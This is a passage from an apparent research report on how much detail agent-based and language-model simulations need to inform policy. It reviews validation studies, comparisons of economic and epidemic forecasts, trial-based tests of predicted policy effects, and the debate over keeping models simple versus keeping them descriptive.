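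The simulated people were also too alike. With demographic details alone, the standard deviation of their survey answers was 70 percent of the real figure, and with interviews and surveys it was 87 percent. This can matter greatly in an agent-based model, where a few unusual people may start a trend. Suppose attitudes follow a normal distribution, and the first people to join a protest are those more than two real standard deviations above the average. A real population of 1,000 would have about 23 such people. A simulation with 87 percent of the real spread would have about 11, and one with 70 percent would have only about 2.

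*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (November 2026) compares groups instead of individuals, and describes a specialised system that can run on a laptop and needs no interviews. The system got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. On held-out questions from survey series it had seen in training, about 4.5 percent of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1 percent for the statistical model. On new questions, however, its error was 4.7 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5, without this specialised training, had an error of 3.3 percent.

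These results are encouraging for predicting survey answers. But the simulated people in these comparisons didn't influence one another, and the surveys didn't measure how anyone responded to a new policy.

### Validating whole simulations

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interacted. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking judges whether the agents' behaviour was believable or arguing that a result resembled a familiar social pattern. In some studies, the judge was a language model. None of the 35 included an adequate sensitivity analysis, and most reported a single run.

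Comparisons with real data can also test the wrong thing. Researchers who simulate social media usually want to know how a platform's design affects its users, but they often check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. Larooij and Törnberg object that writing style is irrelevant unless the design responds to it. When and how users react to one another matters more.

*PolicySim* (2026), a system for testing social-media policies, measures how well agents reproduce users' actions and how opinions shift after news events, as well as comparing text. In its simulations, a recommendation algorithm increased polarisation. The match with past behaviour gives some reason to take that result seriously, but a direct test would compare the predicted increase with what happened when a real platform changed its algorithm.

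Errors that look small in one agent can grow when agents interact. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which agents, like people, tended to follow an early like or dislike, but did so more strongly. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that networks of such agents drift towards consensus. A government that used them to study a divisive reform might see agreement that would never occur in reality. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023), which describes an early system, warned that agents could become more uniform during long runs and that their decisions were too rational.

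### Assumptions in the training data, the prompt and the model

A modeller who uses a language model no longer has to set the burden of working while ill for every worker, so the simulation itself has fewer parameters to fit. However, the language model contains billions of parameters, which reflect its developer's training choices. The modeller can read the rule c > w − s and dispute it, but nobody can inspect a language model's parameters in the same way to find out how much weight it gives to lost pay.

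Language models' training data raise a problem that older agent-based models don't have. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that language models have learned from the scientific literature, so a result that seems spontaneous may repeat a known finding. If language-model agents on a board separate into two groups, for instance, the cause might be their preferences or the many descriptions of Schelling's model in the training text. Testing a simulation on a past epidemic or election has the same weakness, because the language model may have learned the outcome.

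The choice of language model is an assumption too. Park's team found that simulations based on demographic details had much too little variety when they used Claude Opus 5.5, but hardly had this problem when they used the older GPT-4o. A newer model is therefore not necessarily a better simulator in every respect, and a developer's update could change the predicted effect of a policy even if the simulated society stays the same.

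Modellers could find out how much these choices matter by varying them, as they would vary ordinary parameters. The main obstacle is the number of requests to the language model. A simulation with 1,000 agents and 100 steps needs 100,000 requests per run if each agent makes one decision per step. A standard sensitivity analysis of ten parameters takes about 22,500 runs, or more than two billion requests. Making one request per step for each of 20 archetypes, instead of for each agent, would reduce the total to about 45 million. A modeller can still learn a good deal from a much smaller test, for example by repeating the policy comparison with three language models and five wordings of the prompt.

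Language models change the trade-off between realism and generality more than they remove it. The framework becomes very general, since the same program can simulate sick pay, a bank run or an election with a rewritten prompt, but modellers still have to test its accuracy separately for each. These tests are more important because the agents' fluent explanations make the simulation seem more realistic.

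### How the builders reply

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) gives two reasons to prefer agents run by language models. First, the researcher does not directly control a language model, so it is harder to build in the desired answer than in a conventional model, where the researcher writes the rules and then reports what they produce. Second, a language model can reason about a new situation instead of following a fixed rule, so it should be less exposed to the Lucas critique.

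The first point is partly right, although a researcher still chooses the prompt and can try several before reporting one. The second explains why such agents might respond sensibly to a new policy, but it doesn't establish that they respond as people would, and the results of Park's economic games are a reason not to assume so. An agent that always notices a change in incentives and calculates the best response avoids a fixed rule's error of not adapting, but it may adapt more than people would.

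Another reply is that conventional models are worse. According to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), conventional modellers have to foresee every factor that might matter and write it into the rules. If a modeller forgets that parents stay at home when schools close, calibration cannot correct the omission. A language model may include such a factor without explicit instructions. The paper concedes that most earlier work had not calibrated language-model agents against observed behaviour, and presents its own framework as a remedy.

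Park's team try to measure and reduce the distortions. Combining interviews with surveys closed about half of the gap between the demographic simulations and real people on seven of their eight measures. A smaller language model, trained further on other participants' interviews and answers, did better still on several of these measures and predicted 75.2 percent of the survey answers correctly. In the economic games its average error fell to 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. The training also reversed the bias in those choices, making the simulated players too generous instead of too selfish.

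Some modellers make more modest claims. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) uses a language model for bank depositors, but limits them to a strictly defined set of actions and treats their behaviour as a cautious starting assumption that still needs validation and sensitivity analysis. Despite their criticism, Larooij and Törnberg think language-model agents might help researchers study subjects that simple rules handle badly, such as how stories and shared ideas shape a society. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) discuss both their worries and productive ways to combine language models with social simulation.

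Some objections would remain even if the simulations were more accurate. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't simulate a population unless it participates and someone is accountable for how the results are used. For example, a city could simulate how its poorest residents would react to a benefit cut without ever asking them, and might miss a problem that they would have raised but no prompt mentions.

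The shorebird studies suggest a way to test the builders' main claim. Before a government introduces sick pay, modellers could calibrate a language-model simulation, a utility rule and a fixed probability to the same absence records, then publish each one's predictions. The policy would have to start after the language model's training ended, so that its training data could not include the result. If the language-model simulation predicted the change in absences most accurately, and did so again in a second country without recalibration, that would be good evidence that the extra behavioural detail had made it more general.

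## Whether detailed models have predicted better than simple ones

Modellers rarely publish rival predictions of a policy's effect before the policy begins, so there are too few tests to show whether detailed or simple models predict such effects better. Comparisons of forecasts are much more common and slightly favour simple models, though detailed models have often matched them and occasionally beaten them. Few of these comparisons can show whether the level of detail affected accuracy, because the models also differed in their data, builders or calibration.

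### A review of 97 comparisons

The broadest evidence for simple methods comes from fields such as business, economics and elections. In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate.

| Type of method | Comparisons | Simple method better or similar | Extra error of complex methods |
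|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | 4 | 4 | 28.2% |
| Extending past trends | 62 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Models that include causes | 23 | 19 | 25.3% |
| Combining several forecasts | 8 | 7 | 23.9% |

These figures are less relevant to agent-based models than they seem, because Green and Armstrong call a method simple if its users can understand and explain it, and they explicitly don't count the number of variables. One of their best examples of simplicity is a model of US presidential elections with 27 variables, taken from nine earlier models and weighted equally. Its error was 29 percent lower than that of the most accurate of the nine. In this report's terms, the more detailed model predicted better, probably because equal weighting avoided the need to estimate 27 separate weights from a small number of elections.

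Another of their examples comes closer to isolating the effect of detail. Researchers used data from 34 past broadcasts to predict the audiences of 12 televised sporting events. A regression with one explanatory variable had an error 37 percent lower than regressions with two or three. With so few broadcasts, the larger regressions may well have fitted noise in the data.

Green and Armstrong call their assessments crude. They decided which methods counted as simple, and one paper's authors disputed their interpretation of its results. But they published their ratings and repeatedly asked other researchers for evidence in favour of complexity. The studies they describe mostly concern statistical methods, so the review is only indirect evidence about agent-based models.

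Some of the evidence is also out of date. Neural networks did poorly in the contests that the review covers, but machine learning won the 2020 M5 competition, in which teams predicted Walmart's sales. According to Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022), the winner's error was more than 20 percent lower than that of the best standard benchmark. Teams had tens of thousands of related sales records, far more data than a government has on past epidemics or recessions. Fildes and Petropoulos had already argued in *Is there a Golden Rule?* (2014), a reply to a companion article, that no simple rule works without reference to the data.

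### An agent for every Austrian

A more direct test comes from economics. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, simulated Austria with one agent for each of its roughly 8.9 million people and further agents for its firms, which belong to 62 industries. One step represents three months. Each firm plans its output with the rule

planned output = last quarter's demand × (1 + expected growth).

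The firm then looks for workers, materials and, if necessary, a loan. Households spend a fixed share of their expected income, and they are more likely to buy from firms that are large or charge low prices. A firm that can't sell its goods may cut production and lay off workers, who then spend less at other firms. The total output of all the agents is the economy's gross domestic product (GDP).

The modellers took most parameters directly from official statistics or calculated them from accounting identities, so they had little opportunity to tune the model to past GDP. However, every agent forecasts growth with the same simple formula, which predicts the next value of total output from the latest one. The program re-estimates the formula's two coefficients each quarter.

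The team compared this model with four others:

- An autoregressive (AR) model predicts next quarter's growth from this quarter's growth, using two coefficients.
- A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts eight quantities, including GDP, exports and an interest rate, from the latest values of all eight. It has 72 coefficients.
- A vector error correction model (VECM) uses the same eight quantities but also assumes that some of them keep a stable relationship in the long run.
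- A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a type that central banks commonly use, derives the economy's behaviour from households and firms that plan ahead and optimise.

The team started the models from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019 and averaged 500 runs of the agent-based model for each. The table shows their GDP results, converted to approximate percentages. Errors are root mean squared errors, which give large misses extra weight.

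| Model | Error after 1 quarter | Error after 1 year | Error after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |

After three years, the agent-based model's error was about half that of the VAR. But the VAR is a weak benchmark, because at first its 72 coefficients had to be estimated from only 53 quarters of data. The AR model, with two coefficients, did as well as the agent-based model, which simulates the whole country, and the VECM did better than both.

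The agent-based model's advantage over the VAR in forecasting GDP isn't statistically significant. The test covers about ten years, which contain only three separate three-year periods, so even a large difference could be due to chance. For the same reason, the agent-based model could be somewhat better or worse than the AR model.

The Austrian model's detail lets it predict things that a model of total GDP can't, such as which industries will grow. Poledna and colleagues compared its forecasts for ten sectors with those of a VAR. After three years, the agent-based model had the smaller error in six sectors and the larger in four. In real estate its error was 3.7 times as large, which they attribute to the way official statistics estimate rents. A finer breakdown is therefore useful only for sectors where the model represents the main causes of change.

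The team also gave the models the true future paths of exports, imports and government spending. This halved the AR model's three-year error for GDP, from 2.89 to 1.44 percent, a far larger improvement than came from simulating millions of agents. With the same information, the agent-based model's error was about 12 percent lower than the AR model's, and the difference was not significant.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because all the models used revised data and Austria publishes its tables of trade between industries four to five years late.

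### Changing only the number of agents

The Austrian comparison can't isolate the effect of detail because the rival models work in completely different ways. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025) came much closer in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model* by running the same model with different numbers of agents. At the smallest scale, each agent stood for 100,000 people or firms, so the model of Austria had fewer than 100 simulated people. They also adapted the model to Italy.

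The table gives the change in the GDP error relative to an AR model. A negative value means the agent-based model was more accurate.

| One agent represents | Austria, 1 quarter | Austria, 3 years | Italy, 1 quarter | Italy, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −9.0% | +4.9% | +32.8% | −17.8% |
| 1,000 | −8.1% | +8.8% | +38.6% | −15.1% |
| 10 | −7.6% | +2.6% | +38.2% | −13.8% |
| 1 | −7.8% | +2.9% | not run | not run |

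Accuracy hardly depends on the number of agents and differs much more between Austria and Italy. The Italian model did not predict the debt crisis of 2011–13.

This is because the agents are so similar. Firms in the same industry share the same production coefficients, households share the same spending habits, and everyone expects the same growth. Agents can also search for goods and jobs without regard to distance. Replacing one agent with 100,000 near-copies adds computing time but little new information. Di Domenico and colleagues conclude that the model works mainly like a conventional statistical model of the economy, and that data on individuals and industries contribute only marginally.

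The model includes few differences between people, so the result doesn't show that such differences are unimportant. A population might behave differently at different scales if some households had large debts and others had savings.

Changing how agents form expectations affected the forecasts more than changing the number of agents, so a modeller with limited time would have learned more from testing the expectations formula than from simulating every citizen. When the researchers made agents base their expectations on past growth instead of the level of output, the error in forecasting GDP one quarter ahead fell by 28.7 percent. Forecasts two to three years ahead became worse, but not significantly.

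### Adding housing, credit and calibration

The strongest support for adding detail in this group of models comes from Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*. They extended the Austrian model with a housing market, more detailed lending, and households that differ in age, income and wealth, calibrated it separately to 38 countries, and made forecasts from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017.

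| Model | GDP error compared with AR, 1 quarter | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Austrian design | 3% larger | 9% larger | 10% larger |
| Extended and calibrated | 41% smaller | 43% smaller | 62% smaller |

The extended model had lower errors than the original in 33 of the 38 countries, so a few lucky forecasts are unlikely to explain the result. But the extended model adds new markets and rules, and it also has parameters that the researchers fitted to past economic performance, while the original takes its parameters from data and has none to calibrate. The improvement could come from any of these changes.

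In all 38 countries, calibration gave zero weight to firms' individual growth forecasts and to firm-specific causes of price rises, which suggests that some of the model's detail is unnecessary. Of the seven parameters that mattered most for calibration, five concern how firms set production targets and two concern prices. The housing market may still have helped, but the published comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Running the calibrated model with and without that market would show whether it did.

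How error is measured also matters. Wiese and colleagues took the median error of 1,000 individual runs, whereas the Austrian team averaged the runs before calculating the error. If a model's average prediction is exactly right but a typical run misses by 2 percentage points, its error is 2 points by the first method and 0 by the second. Some of the extended model's advantage could therefore come from less random variation between runs. An improvement of this size over a benchmark that is usually hard to beat needs independent replication.

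Some economists expect agent-based models to be most useful in a crisis. *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model* (Hommes and Poledna, 2023) presents a model of the euro area in which firms' ability to borrow depends on the value of their assets. Hommes and Poledna report that it forecast better than VAR and DSGE models. Starting from data before the worst phase of the Great Recession, the model produced a crisis without an external shock, but the crisis was milder than the real one. When they added the fall in exports, the simulated recession became as deep as the real one.

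This shows that the mechanism can produce a crisis, but it is a weaker test of prediction because the modellers already knew about the recession. They had deliberately included features that economists called for after 2008, and the published version, *Forecasting economic crises* (2026), is also about past crises. A stronger test would be to publish the model's warnings in advance and count the false alarms as well as the crises it predicted.

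Central banks have begun to take an interest in agent-based models. *CANVAS* (Hommes, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Bank of Canada's agent-based model forecasts about as well as a VAR and a DSGE model, and describes it as one of the first that a central bank has used to support its projections. The Bank's own summary presents it as part of the next generation of models, at a time when the Bank relied mainly on two others. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), a fast version of the Austrian model's software, carries a disclaimer on behalf of the Italian and British central banks, so it isn't evidence that either bank bases policy on it.

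Matching a DSGE model's accuracy is a modest achievement. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) cites evidence that DSGE models are no more accurate than simple benchmarks more than one quarter ahead. A central bank may still want an agent-based model to represent a failing bank or a broken supply chain, but these results give it little reason to expect better GDP forecasts.

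### Forecasting simulated Ebola outbreaks

In economics, nobody knows the true rules that produce the data. The organisers of the Ebola Forecasting Challenge avoided this problem by simulating outbreaks that resembled the West African epidemic. *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* explains that they used simulated data because the epidemic had ended in most places when they launched the contest in June 2015.

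*Ensemble bootstrap methodology for forecasting dynamic growth processes using differential equations* describes four outbreaks generated by a detailed individual-based model of Liberia. Control measures ended three of them, while the fourth continued to spread after a temporary fall in cases. The quality and quantity of the data varied between outbreaks, but all the teams received the same information about each one.

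In *The RAPIDD Ebola forecasting challenge*, Viboud, Sun and colleagues (2018) compared eight approaches and found no relationship between a model's complexity and its accuracy. This was despite the data coming from a simulation of individuals, which might seem to favour detailed models. The best forecasts of weekly cases came from models with few parameters, fitted to a short, recent part of the outbreak. All the teams did badly on the fourth outbreak.

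Different teams built the models, so skill and judgement varied along with complexity. Eight approaches are also too few to rule out a moderate advantage for simple or detailed models. But the result makes sense for forecasts a few weeks ahead. Recent cases already reflect how people are behaving and how well control measures are working, so a simple model can follow the current trend without representing its causes. Its advantage may disappear if the government introduces a new measure during the forecast period.

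Some forecasters combine the two approaches. During the West African Ebola epidemic, a London team represented known features of the disease, such as the time between infection and illness, but let the rate of transmission vary statistically and estimated it from case data. *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* explains that in an emergency it is difficult to identify all the causes of transmission that a fully mechanistic model needs.

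In a related comparison, *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* tested human experts against models at predicting where Ebola would spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The two performed similarly overall, although the experts slightly overestimated the chance that a small number of cases would persist. If a model only matches experts at forecasting, its detail needs another justification, such as the ability to compare control measures.

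### COVID-19 and combined forecasts

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub gathered forecasts from dozens of teams every week. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated 27 models of COVID-19 deaths in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*. Two-thirds were more accurate than a baseline that carried forward the latest weekly number of deaths. The most consistently accurate forecast combined the others. Teams chose their own data and could revise their models as the pandemic went on, so a ranking of the models wouldn't isolate the effect of detail.

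Combining forecasts works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose one model predicts 80 deaths, another predicts 130, and the true number is 100. The models miss by 20 and 30, but their average, 105, misses by only 5. In general,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

Here the average squared error is (400 + 900)/2 = 650. Each forecast is 25 away from their average, so their variance is 625. The difference is 25, the square of 5.

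The variance can't be negative, so by this measure the average prediction is never worse than the models are on average, though it can be worse than the best model. The formula also gives a reason to keep a detailed model that is less accurate than a simple one. In the example, the model that predicted 130 is the less accurate of the two, but including it reduces the error from 20 to 5. If it had missed in the same direction as the other model, including it would have increased the error.

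Models that share an assumption tend to err in the same direction, which is also a problem for robustness analysis. The evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which made projections months ahead, found that the assumed scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before unexpected new variants made them obsolete. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was more reliable than any single model's, but averaging couldn't account for a variant that all the scenarios had left out.

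*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* recommended combining models to limit the uncertainty of any individual one. It also called for rapid access to total case numbers and for detailed records of some chains of transmission. Those records would help most with detailed models, which need data on who infected whom.

### Why an accurate forecast can give bad policy advice

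A forecasting contest tests predictions only under the policy that was in force. Parameter sets A and B in the earlier school example would score the same in such a contest while schools stayed open, even though only one of them predicts that closing schools would end the epidemic.

Real epidemic models have differed in a similar way. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of 66 publications, notes that models that perform equally well can give different values for R0, the basic reproduction number. If people mix evenly and a vaccine works perfectly, a health service has to vaccinate 1 − 1/R0 of the population to stop an outbreak. That share is a third if R0 is 1.5 and half if R0 is 2. Two models could therefore forecast next week's cases equally well but imply very different amounts of vaccine.

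The Austrian model has produced a policy analysis that is hard to check. Poledna and colleagues simulated the economic effects of the COVID-19 lockdown and found that recovery could take several years, much as Austria's main forecasting institutions expected. In their study of the euro area, Hommes and Poledna describe the actual recovery there as swift. But even a perfect forecast of GDP wouldn't have shown how much economic damage the lockdown caused, because many people would have stayed away from shops and restaurants without a lockdown, and we can't observe how many.

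Forecasts still provide some evidence about whether a model's causal assumptions are right. The Austrian team's test, which gave the model the actual figures for exports and government spending, is more informative than an ordinary forecast because it checks how the model responds to changing conditions. But exports may rise in the same years as domestic spending because both depend on the wider European economy. A model could reproduce that pattern and still be wrong about what would happen if the government alone changed its spending.

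### Predicted policy effects compared with real ones

A randomised trial can test a model's prediction of a policy's effect because it includes a comparison group, which forecasting contests lack. In the late 1990s, Mexico began paying poor families whose children attended school, starting in randomly chosen villages. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Todd and Wolpin (2006) fitted a model of how individual families make decisions about schooling and births, using only data from before the payments began. The effects it predicted tracked those measured in the trial.

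The model could predict the effect of a subsidy that no family had yet received because families already faced different costs of schooling. A child who goes to school gives up wages, and the wages a child could earn varied between families. A subsidy reduces this cost, so the behavioural detail was useful because the data already contained variation much like the policy.

Researchers have less often compared detailed and simpler models on how well they predict the effect of something new. Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed commuters and estimated how they weighed time against cost. *Economic Choices* (2001), McFadden's account of the work, reports that their model of individual choices predicted BART would carry 6.3 percent of commuting trips. The actual share was 6.2 percent. The official forecast, which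 came from a model of total flows between areas, was 15 percent, more than twice the actual share. McFadden admits that his team was somewhat lucky to come so close.

The details a model needs depend on the outcome planners care about. *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2013) compared predictions of the effects of Stockholm's congestion charge with what happened. The city's transport model predicted the fall in traffic well enough to help planners design the scheme. It failed to predict how much shorter the queues would become, because it didn't represent how they build up and clear over time. A planner interested only in the number of cars would not have needed a model of queues.

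These successes support modelling individual decisions, but they are weaker evidence for agent-based models in particular. Interaction is the main reason to simulate agents, but the families in the Mexican model and the commuters in McFadden's didn't influence one another. In the redshank model of Cardiff Bay, the birds did compete with one another, and the model predicted the extra deaths fairly well. The agents in the language-model simulations that Park's team compared with real experiments didn't interact, and the simulations greatly exaggerated the typical effect.

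Interaction also makes a trial harder to run. If a health service vaccinates half the people in a town, the other half catch fewer infections from them, so comparing the two groups underestimates the benefit. Researchers have to compare whole towns instead. A trial with 20,000 people in 20 towns provides closer to 20 independent observations than to 20,000, and chance differences between so few towns can hide a moderate effect.

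## How modellers argue about where to start and when to stop adding detail

Modellers have to choose how much detail to include long before anyone can test their predictions in a trial. Some follow KISS ("keep it simple, stupid") and start with a few assumptions, adding more only when they have to. Others follow KIDS ("keep it descriptive, stupid") and start with everything they have evidence for, then simplify. Both routes could end at the same model, but in practice time and money run out, so the starting point affects how much detail the final model has.

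### Starting simple

In *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, the political scientist Axelrod (2005) recommends the army slogan KISS ("keep it simple, stupid") for agent-based models because researchers and their readers can keep track of only so much. To explain a surprising result, they need to understand everything that went into the simulation. Axelrod once spent several weeks working out whether a counterintuitive result followed from his assumptions or from a programming error. Other researchers also find a simple model easier to reproduce and extend.

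These reasons are about people, so they hold even if the world is complicated. But Axelrod limits the advice to models meant to improve understanding of a basic process. He writes that a simulation built to predict interest rates three months ahead may need quite complicated assumptions, and that accuracy matters more than simplicity in a simulator for training supertanker crews. A health ministry that wants an estimate of deaths under each of two policies can't simply cite Axelrod to justify a small model.

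Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, object to the way KISS modellers test processes one at a time. Social processes interact, so one that has little effect alone may have a large effect in combination with another. Disaffected people who can spread their views on Twitter may behave very differently from disaffected people with only local gossip, or from contented people with Twitter. A modeller who starts with neither disaffection nor Twitter and adds each separately might see little change, drop both and never reach an adequate model.

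The modeller could test processes in pairs instead, but 20 candidate processes make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The modeller therefore needs evidence about the system being modelled to choose which combinations to test.

### Starting from the evidence

Bruce Edmonds and Scott Moss proposed KIDS ("Keep It Descriptive, Stupid") in the mid-2000s. They advised modellers to start with the most straightforward description of the target that takes account of the widest possible range of evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and to simplify only when the evidence or the model's behaviour justifies it.

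Their worked example was a simulation of household water use. Edmonds, in *How are physical and social spaces related*, describes a model of this kind, which Moss began and Olivier Barthelemy developed. Its agents are households on a grid, and they own showers, washing machines and other appliances in roughly the proportions found in the mid-Thames region of England. Each month goes as follows:

1. Each household decides how often to use each appliance. It takes into account its own habits, any official request to save water and the behaviour of its neighbours, especially the neighbour most like itself. Neighbours have an influence only on the use of appliances that they can see.
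2. The program adds up the water that all the households use.
3. The program calculates from weather data how much water is in the ground.
4. If the ground has been too dry for more than a month, an agent representing the authorities asks households to use less, and it asks for larger savings as the drought goes on.

A modeller who started with one number for each household's water use probably wouldn't think to separate appliances that neighbours can see from those they can't. The distinction could matter to a water company, because a campaign's effect might spread from garden to garden without changing how long anyone showers.

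The evidence doesn't cover everything in the model, however. The program places households on the grid at random, and the modeller chooses how many listen mainly to their neighbours and how many to the authorities. Edmonds presents the simulation as a way to find questions for observers to investigate, a modest aim for such a detailed model.

Edmonds also tested a simplification used in many models, where agents influence only those next to them, so the map also serves as the social network. He linked counters on Schelling's board as friends, including some that were far apart, and let fear spread from friend to friend. Frightened counters moved closer to their friends. The two colours separated much more when all friendships were between counters of the same colour than when even a small share linked different colours.

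Edmonds concludes that modellers who leave out social networks have to justify the omission, whereas Puy's team put the burden of proof on those who add detail. Edmonds's experiment only partly supports his conclusion. He designed it to show that a social network can change the outcome, so it doesn't show how often networks matter in real policy questions.

KIDS has a practical weakness too. Sun, Lorscheid and Millington (2016), in *Simple or complicated agent-based models*, warn that simplifying a finished program is slow and difficult. They also observe that the people a model is meant to serve keep asking, "Have you considered …?" A KIDS modeller has evidence for most of these suggestions, so has little reason to refuse them, and may end up with Levins's problem of a model that nobody can analyse.

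### The illusion of generality

Edmonds and Gershenson argue that many simple models, which seem to apply almost anywhere, give only an "illusion of generality". A program's rules are exact, so anyone who runs it will get the same results, but its parts may not refer to anything in particular. A counter on Schelling's board can stand for a family choosing a street or a student choosing a table in a canteen. The model seems to fit both because readers decide each time what the counters mean.

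In *Different Modelling Purposes* (2019), Edmonds, Le Page and colleagues apply this criticism to Axelrod's own best-known simulation, from his 1984 book on cooperation. Strategies play the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times, and tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, survives against many mixtures of rivals. Axelrod connects this result with many real cases of cooperation but doesn't specify how any part of the program corresponds to a measurement. Edmonds and colleagues call such a model an analogy. They value analogies as a source of ideas but find that an analogy's generality tends to disappear once someone specifies what each part represents.

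A model that nobody has compared with a target has no demonstrated generality, however often people cite it. But simple models can be tested. For example, the two-coefficient growth model that matched the simulation of Austria describes measured GDP, so anyone can check it country by country. Adding detail doesn't make a model general either. According to Edmonds and colleagues, a model built to describe a few cases doesn't justify conclusions about others.

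Edmonds and Gershenson suggest that so few modellers carry out the checks because an apparently general model is more attractive, which leads many to put off the comparison with data. Policymakers mainly want a model whose results match what happens, and modellers should want this too.

### What the cod collapse shows about simple models

In July 1992 the Canadian government closed the cod fishery off northeastern Newfoundland and Labrador, which put 30,000 people out of work in a single day. Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019), in *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy*, tell the story as a warning to modellers. For much of the 1980s, official model-based assessments showed a growing stock, and investment in the fishery continued. Inshore fishermen repeatedly disputed the figures. In 1989 the fisheries department revised its models and found it had overestimated the stock by as much as a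 factor of two.

The history only partly supports the view, held by some people, that the failure came from models that were too simple for what they represented. Edmonds and ní Aodha also report that the models grew more intricate as they corresponded less to reality. An official inquiry, the Harris report, criticised the scientists for relying on short, unreliable data series and for being too confident in their predictions.

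Adding detail to a model would not correct bad data. Suppose officials want boats to catch 20 percent of the cod, and they believe there are a million tonnes when there are 500,000. They will allow a catch of 200,000 tonnes, which is 40 percent of the actual stock. A model that followed every fish would lead to the same mistake if its builders calibrated it to the same estimate.

The collapse is better evidence for KIDS's advice about sources. The fishermen's reports were the kind of anecdotal evidence Edmonds and Moss wanted modellers to use. The scientists could have compared the official estimates with the inshore boats' catches and asked why the two disagreed, without writing the reports into a program.

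### Realism in models of climate policy

In *Modelling complex systems of heterogeneous agents to better design sustainability transitions policy*, Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues (2015) argue that greater realism is worth the trouble it causes. They criticise the models that governments most often use for climate policy, which look for the cheapest or best outcome for a whole economy. Such models typically represent all consumers as one fully rational agent, so they leave out differences between people, people's influence on one another and the possibility that early events will decide which technology becomes dominant.

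Leaving out details such as falling costs can change the policy advice. Suppose a unit of electricity costs 120 from solar panels and 80 from gas, and the cost of solar falls by 20 percent every time the total number of panels installed doubles. After two doublings, solar costs about 77. A subsidy that pays for those two doublings makes solar permanently cheaper than gas. In a model that holds costs constant, buyers go back to gas as soon as the subsidy ends, so the subsidy looks like a waste of money.

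Mercure and colleagues accept that models with several possible outcomes may be harder to interpret, but expect them to be easier to relate to reality. Climate scientists already deal with this difficulty by running their simulations many times and reporting probabilities. For economic policy, Mercure's team propose simulating many combinations of policies and keeping those that meet several goals at once, such as continued human development and limits on environmental damage. Politicians would then choose among the remaining combinations.

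The comparison with climate science has a weak point. Edmonds and colleagues note that weather forecasters can rely on well-tested laws of fluid motion, which show what a coarser model may safely leave out. Modellers have no equally reliable laws for how a household chooses a heating system.

Mercure's team also make a narrower argument than their language suggests. They compare models in which people interact with models in which they don't. Most of their criticisms would not apply to a small agent-based model with falling solar costs, two kinds of buyer and some imitation. They make a good case for including those mechanisms, but not for including every power station and street.

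### Choosing detail by purpose

Edmonds and colleagues think that much of the dispute between KISS and KIDS arises because people build models for different purposes. They distinguish seven purposes, and say that models built for each can fail in different ways.

| Purpose | What the model has to do | How it tends to fail | Suitable detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | anticipate data that the modeller doesn't have | users don't know when they can rely on it | code the modeller understands, few parameters |
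| Explanation | show how plausible mechanisms could produce known data | it works only with very special parameter values | the observed mechanisms, few values that nobody can measure |
| Description | record what matters about particular cases | readers apply it to other cases | whatever the evidence supports |
| Theoretical exposition | establish how a set of mechanisms behaves in general | programming errors, too few conditions tested | simple, few parameters |
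| Illustration | make an idea clear | readers take it as evidence about the world | as simple as possible |
| Analogy | suggest a way of thinking | people treat it as an explanation or a forecast | simple and flexible |
| Social learning | help a group to reach a shared understanding | participants lose interest, or trust it too much | enough for participants to recognise their situation |

The two sides swap positions on prediction. Axelrod, who promoted KISS, thought that predictive models might need complicated assumptions, while Edmonds, who helped to invent KIDS, and his colleagues give simplicity an important role. In their view, modellers arrive at a predictive model by trial and error, and can't improve a program they don't understand. Having few parameters also makes it easier to estimate a prediction's uncertainty. They would still include facts that are beyond doubt, such as the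 rules of the electoral college in a program that forecasts US presidential elections. The forecasting comparisons slightly favour simple models, which fits this view better than Axelrod's.

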